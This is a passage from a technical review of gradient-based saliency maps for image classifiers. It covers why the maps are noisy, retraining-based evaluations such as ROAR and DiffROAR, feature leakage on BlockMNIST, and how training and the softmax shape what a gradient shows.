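Low correlation between the gradients of images that look the same degrades a saliency map. Low correlation is acceptable for unrelated images, since a gradient that is the same for every image can't show where an object is.

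Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks at initialisation, before training, so they did not show that gradients are shattered in trained networks. They expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. The networks people use may also be less affected, because badly shattered networks train poorly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a plain ReLU network with 198 layers reached less than 40% accuracy, which was worse than a linear model. A plain network with specially chosen starting weights that prevented shattering did about as well as a residual network.

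### Rival explanations of the speckle

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers had built a series of improved methods on explanations nobody had properly tested. They collected three explanations from earlier work. Smilkov and colleagues had suggested two, that the speckle accurately reflects how the network works or that it comes from discontinuous gradients. The third was that saturation leaves important pixels with small derivatives.

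Saturation is the least convincing explanation of speckle. It explains dark pixels on the dog, but not bright ones on the wall behind it. At most, it makes the wall more conspicuous by darkening the dog, because software usually scales a map to its brightest pixels.

Kim and colleagues proposed a fourth explanation, that maps are speckled because networks don't filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. A ReLU lets through any positive value, whether or not the feature it represents is relevant to the class. A texture in the background can therefore activate units in layer after layer, and the backward pass then returns a nonzero gradient to that part of the image.

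Kim and colleagues first tested whether the speckle accurately shows which pixels matter to the network's decision. They replaced the top-left 10 × 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a network on the altered images. The patch was unrelated to the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. But the gradient inside the patch was consistently nonzero across test images, and they concluded that saliency maps can be inaccurate.

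That conclusion is too strong. A nonzero derivative in the patch correctly indicates that the logit would change if the patch changed. In the measured version of the experiment, the patch was the same in every image, so training did not penalize sensitivity to it. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position, so a unit that detects edges on a cat will also respond to edges in the patch. The experiment does show that a nonzero gradient does not prove that a region helped the network tell the classes apart.

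In the second experiment, they separated objects from backgrounds in 100 correctly classified images. They then switched off activations inside the network, in random order, and recorded how far the correct class's logit stayed above the highest other logit. Switching off activations on the object reduced this margin more than switching off activations in the background. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, the network seemed to pass on background features about as readily as object features. They left counting the activations to future work.

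Neither experiment tests whether discontinuous gradients cause speckle, since neither compares the maps of nearly identical images. Kim and colleagues say that their result doesn't imply that all the noise corresponds to irrelevant features. The two accounts are compatible, because a tiny change to the image will block a background feature that only just passes a ReLU, and the gradient will then jump.

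### Thresholding the backward pass

If irrelevant features cause the speckle, blocking them during backpropagation should remove it. Kim and colleagues did this with a method called Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad. It passes the gradient R back through a ReLU with activation a only if a × R exceeds a threshold, whereas ordinary backpropagation requires only that a be positive. They set the threshold separately in each layer so that a chosen percentage of units falls below it.

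The RectGrad paper illustrates the rule with a layer whose output is a1 + 10a2 − 100a3 + 1000a4. If the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0), the ordinary backward pass sends gradients of 1, 10 and −100 through the first three units and blocks the fourth because its activation is 0. The products of activation and gradient, a × R, are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold lets only the top unit through, RectGrad keeps a2, which adds the most to the output. At the pixels, the method multiplies the gradient by the image and sets negative results to zero.

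On ImageNet photographs of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentile gave nearly identical maps, probably because most activations in a ReLU network are zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above the 95th they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The person making the map therefore decides how much counts as relevant by choosing the threshold.

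To check that RectGrad did more than tidy up the picture, Kim and colleagues ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, replaced some of them with a constant, and retrained the network. If the ranking is good, accuracy drops quickly when the top pixels go and stays high when the bottom pixels go. They summarised each test in one number, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Removing top pixels | Removing bottom pixels |
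|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain gradient did no better than a random ranking on either test. This may be partly due to the set-up. Kim and colleagues first set most of the scores in the competing maps to zero, to make the maps about as sparse as RectGrad's, and this destroyed the order among the pixels whose scores were zeroed.

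RectGrad multiplies its result by the image, so gradient × input is a fairer comparison than the plain gradient. This multiplication accounted for almost nine-tenths of RectGrad's advantage over the plain gradient when the highest-ranked pixels were removed, but only about a quarter when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed. Thresholding therefore seems to help mostly in identifying pixels that can be discarded, which fits the idea that irrelevant features pass through the network.

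The random patch test is less clear evidence for Kim and colleagues' explanation. RectGrad put little weight on the patch, but so did DeepLIFT, which doesn't filter features by relevance. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a baseline image, and its developers designed it to deal with saturation.

### Two kinds of noise

In this literature, "noise" can mean fluctuation, where nearly identical images get different maps, or graininess, where neighbouring pixels in one map get very different scores. Only graininess is visible in a single saliency map. Balduzzi and colleagues studied fluctuation, as did Smilkov and colleagues when they followed a single pixel.

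A gradient map's spatial noise and its sensitivity to small input changes can occur separately. If a linear classifier has weights of +1 and −1 scattered at random, its gradient looks like random noise but is the same for every image. If a logit has a ripple that depends on the average brightness of the left half of the image, the derivative is uniform across that half but swings from strongly positive to strongly negative as the image brightens imperceptibly.

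Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine grid in a ResNet-50 to max pooling. They also found that, averaged over 1,000 images, maps made from gradients contained more fine detail than maps made by covering or altering parts of the image. For gradient × input, their blurring filter, FORGrad, worked best with a cut-off of 10, which removes nearly all of the map's fine detail, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered.

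Their results also suggest that grain and fluctuation are separate problems. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image, should reduce fluctuation. It raised their main faithfulness score from the plain gradient's 0.18 to 0.23. Filtering the SmoothGrad maps then raised it to 0.37, the highest score in the comparison. If all the grain came from fluctuation, averaging would have removed most of it, and filtering would have helped little. Averaging would not remove a grid produced by pooling layers if the grid stays in the same place in every copy's gradient.

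Smoother maps didn't always score better, however. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and so gives a coarse map, scored 0.17, slightly below the plain gradient. The score may also be biased towards coarse maps. It partly depends on how quickly the network recognises an object as pixels appear on a blank image, and a connected piece of a dog is probably easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. Muzellec and colleagues suspect that their other test, on which filtering made little difference, favours fine detail, because random maps with finer detail scored higher on it.

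### Simpler maps and more faithful maps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that a gradient map is grainy because the network relies on high-frequency information, not because of noise, and that smoothing the map hides a real property of the network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the rule in the sine example, that differentiation multiplies each ripple by its frequency. The ripples in that example appear as pixel values change, whereas grain is a pattern across the image. Their theorem connects the two for data in which neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs. Under that condition, the more strongly a network's output depends on fast ripples, the more fine detail its gradient map will contain. The proof approximates the network near one sharp change in its output, so it supports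 a general tendency rather than a prediction for a particular photograph.

Their measure of grain, called expected frequency, is the average spatial frequency in a map, weighted by the power at each frequency. A map with three-quarters of its power at frequency 1 and one-quarter at frequency 9 has an expected frequency of 3. They measure unfaithfulness by the "explanation gap", which they compute as the difference between a map's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient.

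To test the theory, they replaced the ReLUs with SoftPlus, a smooth version defined as (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)). A ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. With β = 0.9, SoftPlus's derivative rises gradually, from 0.29 at x = −1 to 0.71 at x = 1. Larger values of β make SoftPlus more like a ReLU. Across four image datasets, with ten training runs each, expected frequency rose on average with β. The table gives expected frequencies, multiplied by 10,000, with explanation gaps in brackets. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

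| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 (0) | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.293 (0.097) |
| Convolutional, SoftPlus, Imagenette | 0.202 (0) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.177 (0.025) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 (0) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.133 (0.130) |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 (0) | 0.221 (0.001) | 0.181 (0.041) |

Rounding the ReLUs nearly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, so sharp gates seem to cause much of the noise in these networks. It also made the plain gradient simpler than any smoothed map of the ReLU network. But that simpler map explains a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a ReLU network already in use.

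For most comparisons, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy, 60% for Imagenette, so that they could compare equally accurate networks. When they trained the networks for longer, those with smoother activations reached lower accuracy, and the relation between β and fine detail became less clear. In a vision transformer trained from scratch, the result went slightly against the theory, with 0.239 for ReLUs and 0.248 for GELU, a smoother activation function.

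Batch normalisation also greatly increased the fine detail in the gradient, while skip connections changed it only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the small effect of skip connections is surprising given the results of Balduzzi and colleagues. Skip connections may reduce fluctuation, making gradients more alike across images, without reducing the grain of any one map, which could explain the result.

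The explanation gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient scores zero by definition, because every other map is compared with it. The gap also doesn't depend on location, since shifting or rotating a map doesn't change its expected frequency. If we shifted the plain gradient's map so that its bright pixels moved from a dog to a wall, the gap would still be zero. The gap does measure how much fine detail a method has removed, but not whether that detail was worth keeping, which is the question in dispute.

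Results on smoothing conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites work from 2020 in which smoothing made gradient maps less faithful, whereas Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering improved their main score. Both findings can be correct if the tests measure different things.

### Whether a noisy-looking map is uninformative

A gradient map can look noisy and still be informative. The map of the linear classifier with random weights looks like static, but multiplying each weight by the change in its pixel and adding up the results predicts the effect of any change to the image, however large. The four-pixel adding classifier has a uniform map, which looks clean but can't be used to locate anything.

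In deep networks, the gradient also contains information that a random pattern lacks. When Muzellec and colleagues shuffled the gradient's values among the pixels, or replaced them with random numbers, the result predicted the effect of small image changes less well than the original gradient did.

Adversarial examples provide more striking evidence. Kim and colleagues made some by changing every pixel value by at most 0.01, in a direction given by the sign of a gradient. People can't see the change, but it can alter the predicted class. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the derivatives were equal in size and stayed constant over the step, changing every value in the direction of its derivative would typically move the output about 390 times as far as changing each value by the same amount in a random direction. That advantage comes entirely from the pattern of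 signs in the gradient, which looks like static to a person.

So a grainy gradient can be very informative about how tiny, coordinated changes to many pixels affect the model's output. There is much weaker evidence that it shows which visible part of the picture mattered, which is what people usually want to learn from a saliency map. In Kim and colleagues' retraining tests, ranking pixels by the plain gradient worked no better than ranking them at random.

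*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* says it is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or the limits of the method. The answer probably differs across the speckle. If a bright spot stays on the same part of the object both when the image changes imperceptibly and when the object moves, it is unlikely to be a fluctuation or a grid caused by strides and pooling. Covering that part of the image would then show whether the logit depends on it.

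## Whether large gradients mark the pixels a network uses

To test a whole saliency map, researchers delete the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels, then larger shares, and record how fast the network's accuracy falls. A steep fall seems to show that the map marks the pixels the network uses.

But a network trained on intact photographs may misclassify photographs with missing pixels because the holes themselves are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed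 to recognise the class, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures looked unlike its training data. Since removing random pixels can reduce accuracy this much, a steep fall after removing the pixels a saliency map ranks highest is weak evidence that the map identifies the pixels the network uses.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues call their alternative ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace each image's top-ranked pixels with the mean colour. They then train a new network with the same architecture and random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. As in Kim and colleagues' retraining tests, low accuracy after removing the top pixels counts in favour of the map.

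They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. For comparison, they also tried two rankings that don't depend on the network, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Squared SmoothGrad averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image.

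| Dataset (accuracy on intact images) | Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (76.68) | Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| | Edges | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| | Plain gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| | Squared SmoothGrad | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| Food 101 (84.54) | Random | 80.66 | 75.80 | 68.37 |
| | Edges | 81.17 | 78.91 | 69.58 |
| | Plain gradient | 83.79 | 83.09 | 78.36 |
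| | Squared SmoothGrad | 79.29 | 64.83 | 8.34 |
| Birdsnap (66.65) | Random | 60.11 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| | Edges | 59.73 | 56.30 | 44.33 |
| | Plain gradient | 62.12 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
| | Squared SmoothGrad | 42.88 | 32.98 | 12.40 |

The plain gradient did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets, whatever the share of pixels removed. On Food 101, removing the half of the pixels that the gradient ranked highest lowered the new network's accuracy by less than two points. Two other gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, also did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for those two methods on CIFAR-10, where accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

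### Strongly negative pixels at the bottom of the ranking

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed derivatives, whereas Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values. Ranking by signed derivative puts pixels with strongly negative derivatives last, below pixels that hardly affect the logit.

A companion test suggests that this probably matters a good deal. In KAR (Keep And Retrain), Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. On ImageNet, a network trained on only the top 10% of the gradient ranking reached 67.63% accuracy. Removing the top 90% instead, so that the network trained on only the bottom 10%, gave 66.75%, and a random 10% gave about 63.6%. Both ends of the ranking were therefore more useful than a random selection, as expected if both contained the pixels with large derivatives.

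Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the gradient, which ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute values used in the usual gradient map. The squared gradient did slightly better than random, so it is a little unfair to cite ROAR as proof that the usual map is worse than guessing.

The shape of the holes may have helped the retrained networks too. If a map traced a bird perfectly, removing the top-ranked pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole, and a new network could learn to recognise the bird by its outline, so a very good map could get a poor score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, credit earlier researchers with identifying this problem and designing a variant called ROAD to reduce it.

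### Adding up the two tests

Mundhenk and colleagues combined the keep and remove tests into a single ImageNet score. The score is the sum of the five keep accuracies minus the sum of the five removal accuracies, all expressed as fractions. The random row in the table gives the score, calculated the same way, for Hooker and colleagues' random ranking.

| Map | Sum when keeping top pixels | Sum when removing top pixels | Score |
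|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.43 | 3.43 | 0.00 |
| Plain gradient | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| SMOE Scale | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| SMOE Scale with Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

The rows for the plain gradient and squared SmoothGrad are sums of Hooker and colleagues' accuracies, so they don't independently confirm ROAR's result on gradients. The new evidence concerns Grad-CAM++ and SMOE Scale, which both scored far above the plain gradient. Grad-CAM++ makes a coarse map by weighting a late layer's activations with gradients. SMOE Scale, which Mundhenk and colleagues invented, scores each location by how large and how uneven its activations are across channels, and it needs no backward pass.

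Almost all of that difference comes from the removal test. When networks trained on only the pixels that a map ranked highest, the choice of map hardly mattered, and the plain gradient did slightly better than squared SmoothGrad. With 10% of the pixels kept, squared SmoothGrad's selection gave 63.25% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as a random selection. This is odd, because removing the pixels it ranks highest severely reduces a network's accuracy.

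### Maps that score well because they are smooth

The arrangement of the removed pixels can explain this. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered holes do little harm, but holes clustered in one place may remove the bird's head entirely. If only a tenth of the pixels are kept, scattered pixels give a rough view of the whole picture, while a single clump shows only one part.

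Song and colleagues measured the effect using CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither procedure uses information about a network or the bird's position.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing a random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
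| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The random rectangle scores very well as a saliency map under ROAR. Song and colleagues tested ordinary maps on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. They measured smoothness by total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores.

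They also blurred saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* likewise found that smoothing one of its maps raised that map's ROAR performance to the level of Grad-CAM's.

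Despite the inequality, the blurred maps may be no worse, and their better scores may be valid. Averaging neighbouring pixels' scores can reveal a region that speckle had hidden, much as averaging repeated measurements can reveal a small difference. The random rectangle is better evidence of a bias because it contains no hidden signal.

It is hard to determine how much of squared SmoothGrad's success comes from clumping. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects. With 10% of the pixels removed, squared SmoothGrad beat random pixels by 17 points on Birdsnap, while the random rectangle beat them by 10 points on CUB-200. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, but it suggests that clumping doesn't explain all of squared SmoothGrad's success. For the plain gradient, the bias means that a low ROAR score partly reflects the map's graininess,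 so the score alone isn't enough to conclude that the bright pixels are in the wrong part of the picture.

### A new network may use different pixels

A more basic drawback of retraining is that the new network can learn to use information the original ignored. Suppose a bird's beak and tail each identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. If we remove the beak and retrain, the new network will learn to use the tail, and its accuracy won't fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that highlights the beak, even though the map is right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is gone, which is why they tested several levels of removal.

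They used artificial data with 16 features to demonstrate the advantage of retraining. Four features contained a weak signal that determined the class, and all 16 contained a strong disturbance unrelated to the class. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without the signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

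The 12 features are suppressors, like x2 in the two-pixel example, so deleting them removes inputs the original model was using. A retrained model can do without them because it learns to cancel the disturbance with the four remaining features. Hooker and colleagues regard the result without retraining as a mistake, but it reflects the original model's use of the 12 features.

So ROAR correctly showed where the class information was, and deletion without retraining correctly showed that the original model also depended on other features. In photographs, neither test reliably shows what a network uses, because the holes left by deleted pixels disrupt the original network's predictions and a retrained network can rely on other features.

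### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps more directly. The assumption is that pixels with larger gradient magnitudes matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. To test it, they compared the two ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy from the top k% of pixels − accuracy from the bottom k% of pixels

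To compute each term, they kept only that term's pixels, set the rest to zero, trained a new network on the resulting images and measured its accuracy. If the top 10% of pixels gave an accuracy of 60% and the bottom 10% gave 45%, DiffROAR would be 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

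The ranking used the absolute derivatives of the predicted class's logit, so it avoids ROAR's problem with signs. The subtraction also removes some of the bias towards smooth maps. In a smooth random pattern, the highest and lowest regions have similar shapes, so neither should have an advantage. A map whose high scores form one clump and whose low scores are scattered could still produce a misleading result.

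Shah and colleagues applied the test to four datasets, with values of k from 5% upwards and five runs for each. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause errors. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
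| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | Fully connected | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

Large gradients can mark useful pixels, as they do in the SVHN network. It may help that the digit that determines the class is near the middle of each SVHN picture, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the clothes in Fashion MNIST are also centred and the gradient failed there.

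The negative results aren't universal among convolutional networks either. With k at 20%, Shah and colleagues report scores of about −5 points for DenseNet-121, +2 for Inception-V3 and +1 for VGG-11. Adversarial training raised the score to about 15 points. For ordinary networks, the evidence supports the claim that gradient magnitude indicates very little about which pixels are useful. The stronger claim that larger gradients mark less useful pixels holds only for some architectures.

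Shah and colleagues checked several other explanations of their results. The pattern stayed the same when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, changed the learning rate, or used the gradient of the training loss instead of the logit. Without retraining, the results varied more between architectures, and fully connected networks passed the test with or without adversarial training.

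DiffROAR still depends on retraining and assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues call this assumption the method's major limitation, but support it with earlier findings that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features. Those findings make the assumption reasonable for networks trained on the same pictures, but give weaker support for networks that see only a tenth of each picture.

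### A digit and an empty block

To avoid retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the information was. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

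Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues set the whole null block to zero, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. A map that shows which block led to the prediction should therefore highlight the digit and leave the null block dark.

The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. This happened with a ResNet-18 and with a fully connected network, and again when Shah and colleagues used other pairs of digits or all ten. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

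Shah and colleagues explain their result by feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image is also large in places where the evidence appears in other images. Since half of the training images have the digit at the top, the gradient is large at the top even when the digit is at the bottom.

They tested this with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. If the lines in the null block had caused the large gradients there, those gradients should have stayed large. Instead, the gradients of ordinary networks now highlighted the digit and not the null block. The only change was where the digit could appear in other images, so this is good evidence for feature leakage.

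Convolutional networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top, which only has digits at the top, scored about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did this poorly even though a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in the image. Shah and colleagues explain that convolutional networks can learn absolute position from the edges of the image, and the blocks here are close to the edges.

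Other saliency methods also highlighted the null block. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, all did so, as did occlusion, which uses no gradients.

The occlusion result suggests a gap in the argument that the null block doesn't matter. Covering part of the block evidently changed the logit, even though zeroing the whole block left the predicted class unchanged. This is possible because a logit can fall from 12 to 8 without changing which class comes first. Shah and colleagues' check shows that the network can reach the right decision without the null block, but not that the logit doesn't depend on it.

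BlockMNIST images are also much simpler than photographs. The digit can appear in only two positions, the distractor is always the same, and models classify the images almost perfectly. In a photograph, an object can appear nearly anywhere, so leakage could spread over the whole picture, but experiments on BlockMNIST can't measure how strong that effect is.

### Why the gradient spreads to other positions

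Shah and colleagues proved that feature leakage occurs in a simplified version of this problem. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers. Only one block, chosen at random from the first d/2, contains a fixed pattern u multiplied by the class y, which is +1 or −1. Every block also contains a little random noise of size at most η.

The smallest version has ten blocks of one pixel each and no noise. One of the first five pixels is +1 or −1, and the other nine pixels are 0. The class is the sign of the nonzero pixel. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), a person would want a map that highlights the third pixel.

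The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on both layers of such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one that makes the score of its least certain training example as high as possible. Shah and colleagues proved that, if η is less than 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. This holds for every input, wherever the pattern is.

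Their proof constructs the classifier explicitly. In the ten-pixel version, let s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5. Apart from a constant factor, the logit is

f(x) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s)

For s between −1 and 1, this equals 2s, so the network adds up the first five pixels, much like the four-pixel adding classifier. In the 3 × 3 example, ReLU gates made the gradient move with the bright pixel. This network also has ReLU gates, but each hidden unit gives the same weight to all five positions, so opening or closing a gate can change the size of the gradient but not how it is distributed among them.

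A network with separate hidden units for each position behaves differently. Consider

g(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(x_i − 1/3) − ReLU(−x_i − 1/3)]

with the sum taken over the first five pixels. This network also classifies every input correctly. For the example input, only the gate for the third pixel is open, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a network of this form, but they haven't proved it.

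So two networks can give the same correct answers on all the data while the gradient shows the pixel's position in only one of them. Whether a gradient shows where the evidence is depends on how the network computes its answer, which can't be inferred from its accuracy.

The theorem covers only the case of one hidden layer, infinite width and very little noise (for d = 10, η must be below 0.01), and it assumes that training converges. It shows that at least one max-margin solution has this gradient, but not that training always finds it. In experiments with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training did give equal gradients on all five relevant pixels, and adversarial training gave a gradient that picked out the right one. The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks or photographs, so the evidence for those is experimental.

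### Whether a gradient on the empty block is an error

One defence of gradients is that the null block should have large gradients. The network has learned that digits may appear in either place, so it would respond to part of a digit drawn there. The gradient correctly shows that a small change in the null block would affect the logit. The BlockMNIST-Top experiment supports this defence, because networks that could barely classify a digit at the bottom had little gradient there.

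Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they argue that it misleads people who use the maps. A person who sees a bright null block will conclude that the pattern of lines was important, even though the network would have made the same decision without it.

In the ten-pixel example, the defence is right about sensitivity, and Shah and colleagues are right about contribution. As with the four-pixel classifier, gradient × input would find the right pixel, but only because the other pixels are exactly zero. The lines in BlockMNIST's null block aren't zero, so multiplying the gradient by the image would leave them visible.

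The defence also has a limit, because a gradient isn't a reliable guide to what would happen if a whole digit appeared in the null block. In the network g, when the 1 is in third place, the gradient at the first pixel is 0 because the gate opens only once the pixel exceeds 1/3. Yet changing that pixel from 0 to 1 would double the logit, from 2/3 to 4/3. A network might therefore respond to an object placed in a dark region of its gradient map, and it hasn't necessarily found an object in a bright one.

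In the workshop paper *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) reach a similar conclusion. They accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which gradients did not necessarily find the features important to a model's prediction.

### Planted triggers and game-playing agents

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) examined whether saliency maps can help people find faults in a network, even if the maps fail as measurements. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appeared in the picture, so they knew what caused the wrong answers. They then tried 16 saliency and related methods on images that contained the triggers, and the methods often failed to pick out the triggers.

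This test comes closer to practical use than ROAR, and it needs no retraining after pixels are removed. But a planted trigger is unusual evidence, because the network may respond to it so strongly that saturation makes the derivative small. The network may also use only part of the patch, so a map that leaves the rest dark isn't necessarily wrong.

Results from agents that play Atari games are more mixed. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2018) found plain gradient maps hard to interpret, and got clearer maps by blurring one small region of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski et al., 2020) was more positive, finding that gradient-based maps can reveal when an agent has memorised a sequence of moves instead of responding to the screen, a fault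 that a high game score can hide.

These findings are compatible. Rosynski and colleagues used a range of gradient-based methods, so their result doesn't show that the plain gradient works on its own. Their task was also easier, because noticing that an agent ignores the screen takes much less spatial precision than identifying the object it reacts to. In both cases, people judged the maps largely by eye, which favours maps that make sense to a person, whether or not they show which pixels the network uses.

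## How training shapes the gradient map

In the BlockMNIST experiment, the gradient of an adversarially trained network highlighted only the digit, while that of an ordinary network also highlighted the empty block. The same formula produced both maps, so at least some of the problems with gradient maps come from the networks rather than from differentiation. In principle, a network can classify every image correctly whatever form its logit gradient takes.

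### The same classifier with a different gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. If the logits are f_1, f_2 and so on, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so the factor cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of logit i changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g.

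Suppose an image has two pixels, x1 and x2. The "dog" logit is 3x1 and the "cat" logit is x1. The probability of "dog" depends only on the difference, 2x1, so x2 doesn't affect it. The table shows what happens when we add g(x) = 5x2 − 3x1 to both logits.

| | Original network | Network with g added |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 3x1 | 5x2 |
| Cat logit | x1 | 5x2 − 2x1 |
| Probability of "dog" at x = (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
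| Gradient of the dog logit | (3, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of dog logit minus cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The second network's map for "dog" is dark at the only pixel that affects the probabilities and bright at the one that doesn't. In a larger image, g could be a weighted sum of pixels whose weights form a picture of a teapot, and that teapot would appear in every logit's gradient. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favour either network.

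The gradient is still accurate, since the second network's dog logit does respond to x2. But an input that changes one logit doesn't necessarily change the decision.

### Taking differences, or differentiating after the softmax

The last row of the table suggests an obvious reply, that g cancels if we subtract one logit from another. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, also point out that the decision depends on the differences between scores and need not depend on any individual score. One of their maps uses the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and the logit of the class closest to overtaking it. Such a map explains why the network chose "dog" over "cat", and may look different if the rival is "wolf".

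Differentiating after the softmax removes g as well. For the cross-entropy loss of class i, which is −ln p_i, the gradient is

∇ℓ_i = −∇f_i + Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

The probabilities add up to one, so the −∇g and +∇g terms cancel. At x = (1, 1), both networks in the table give the gradient (−0.24, 0).

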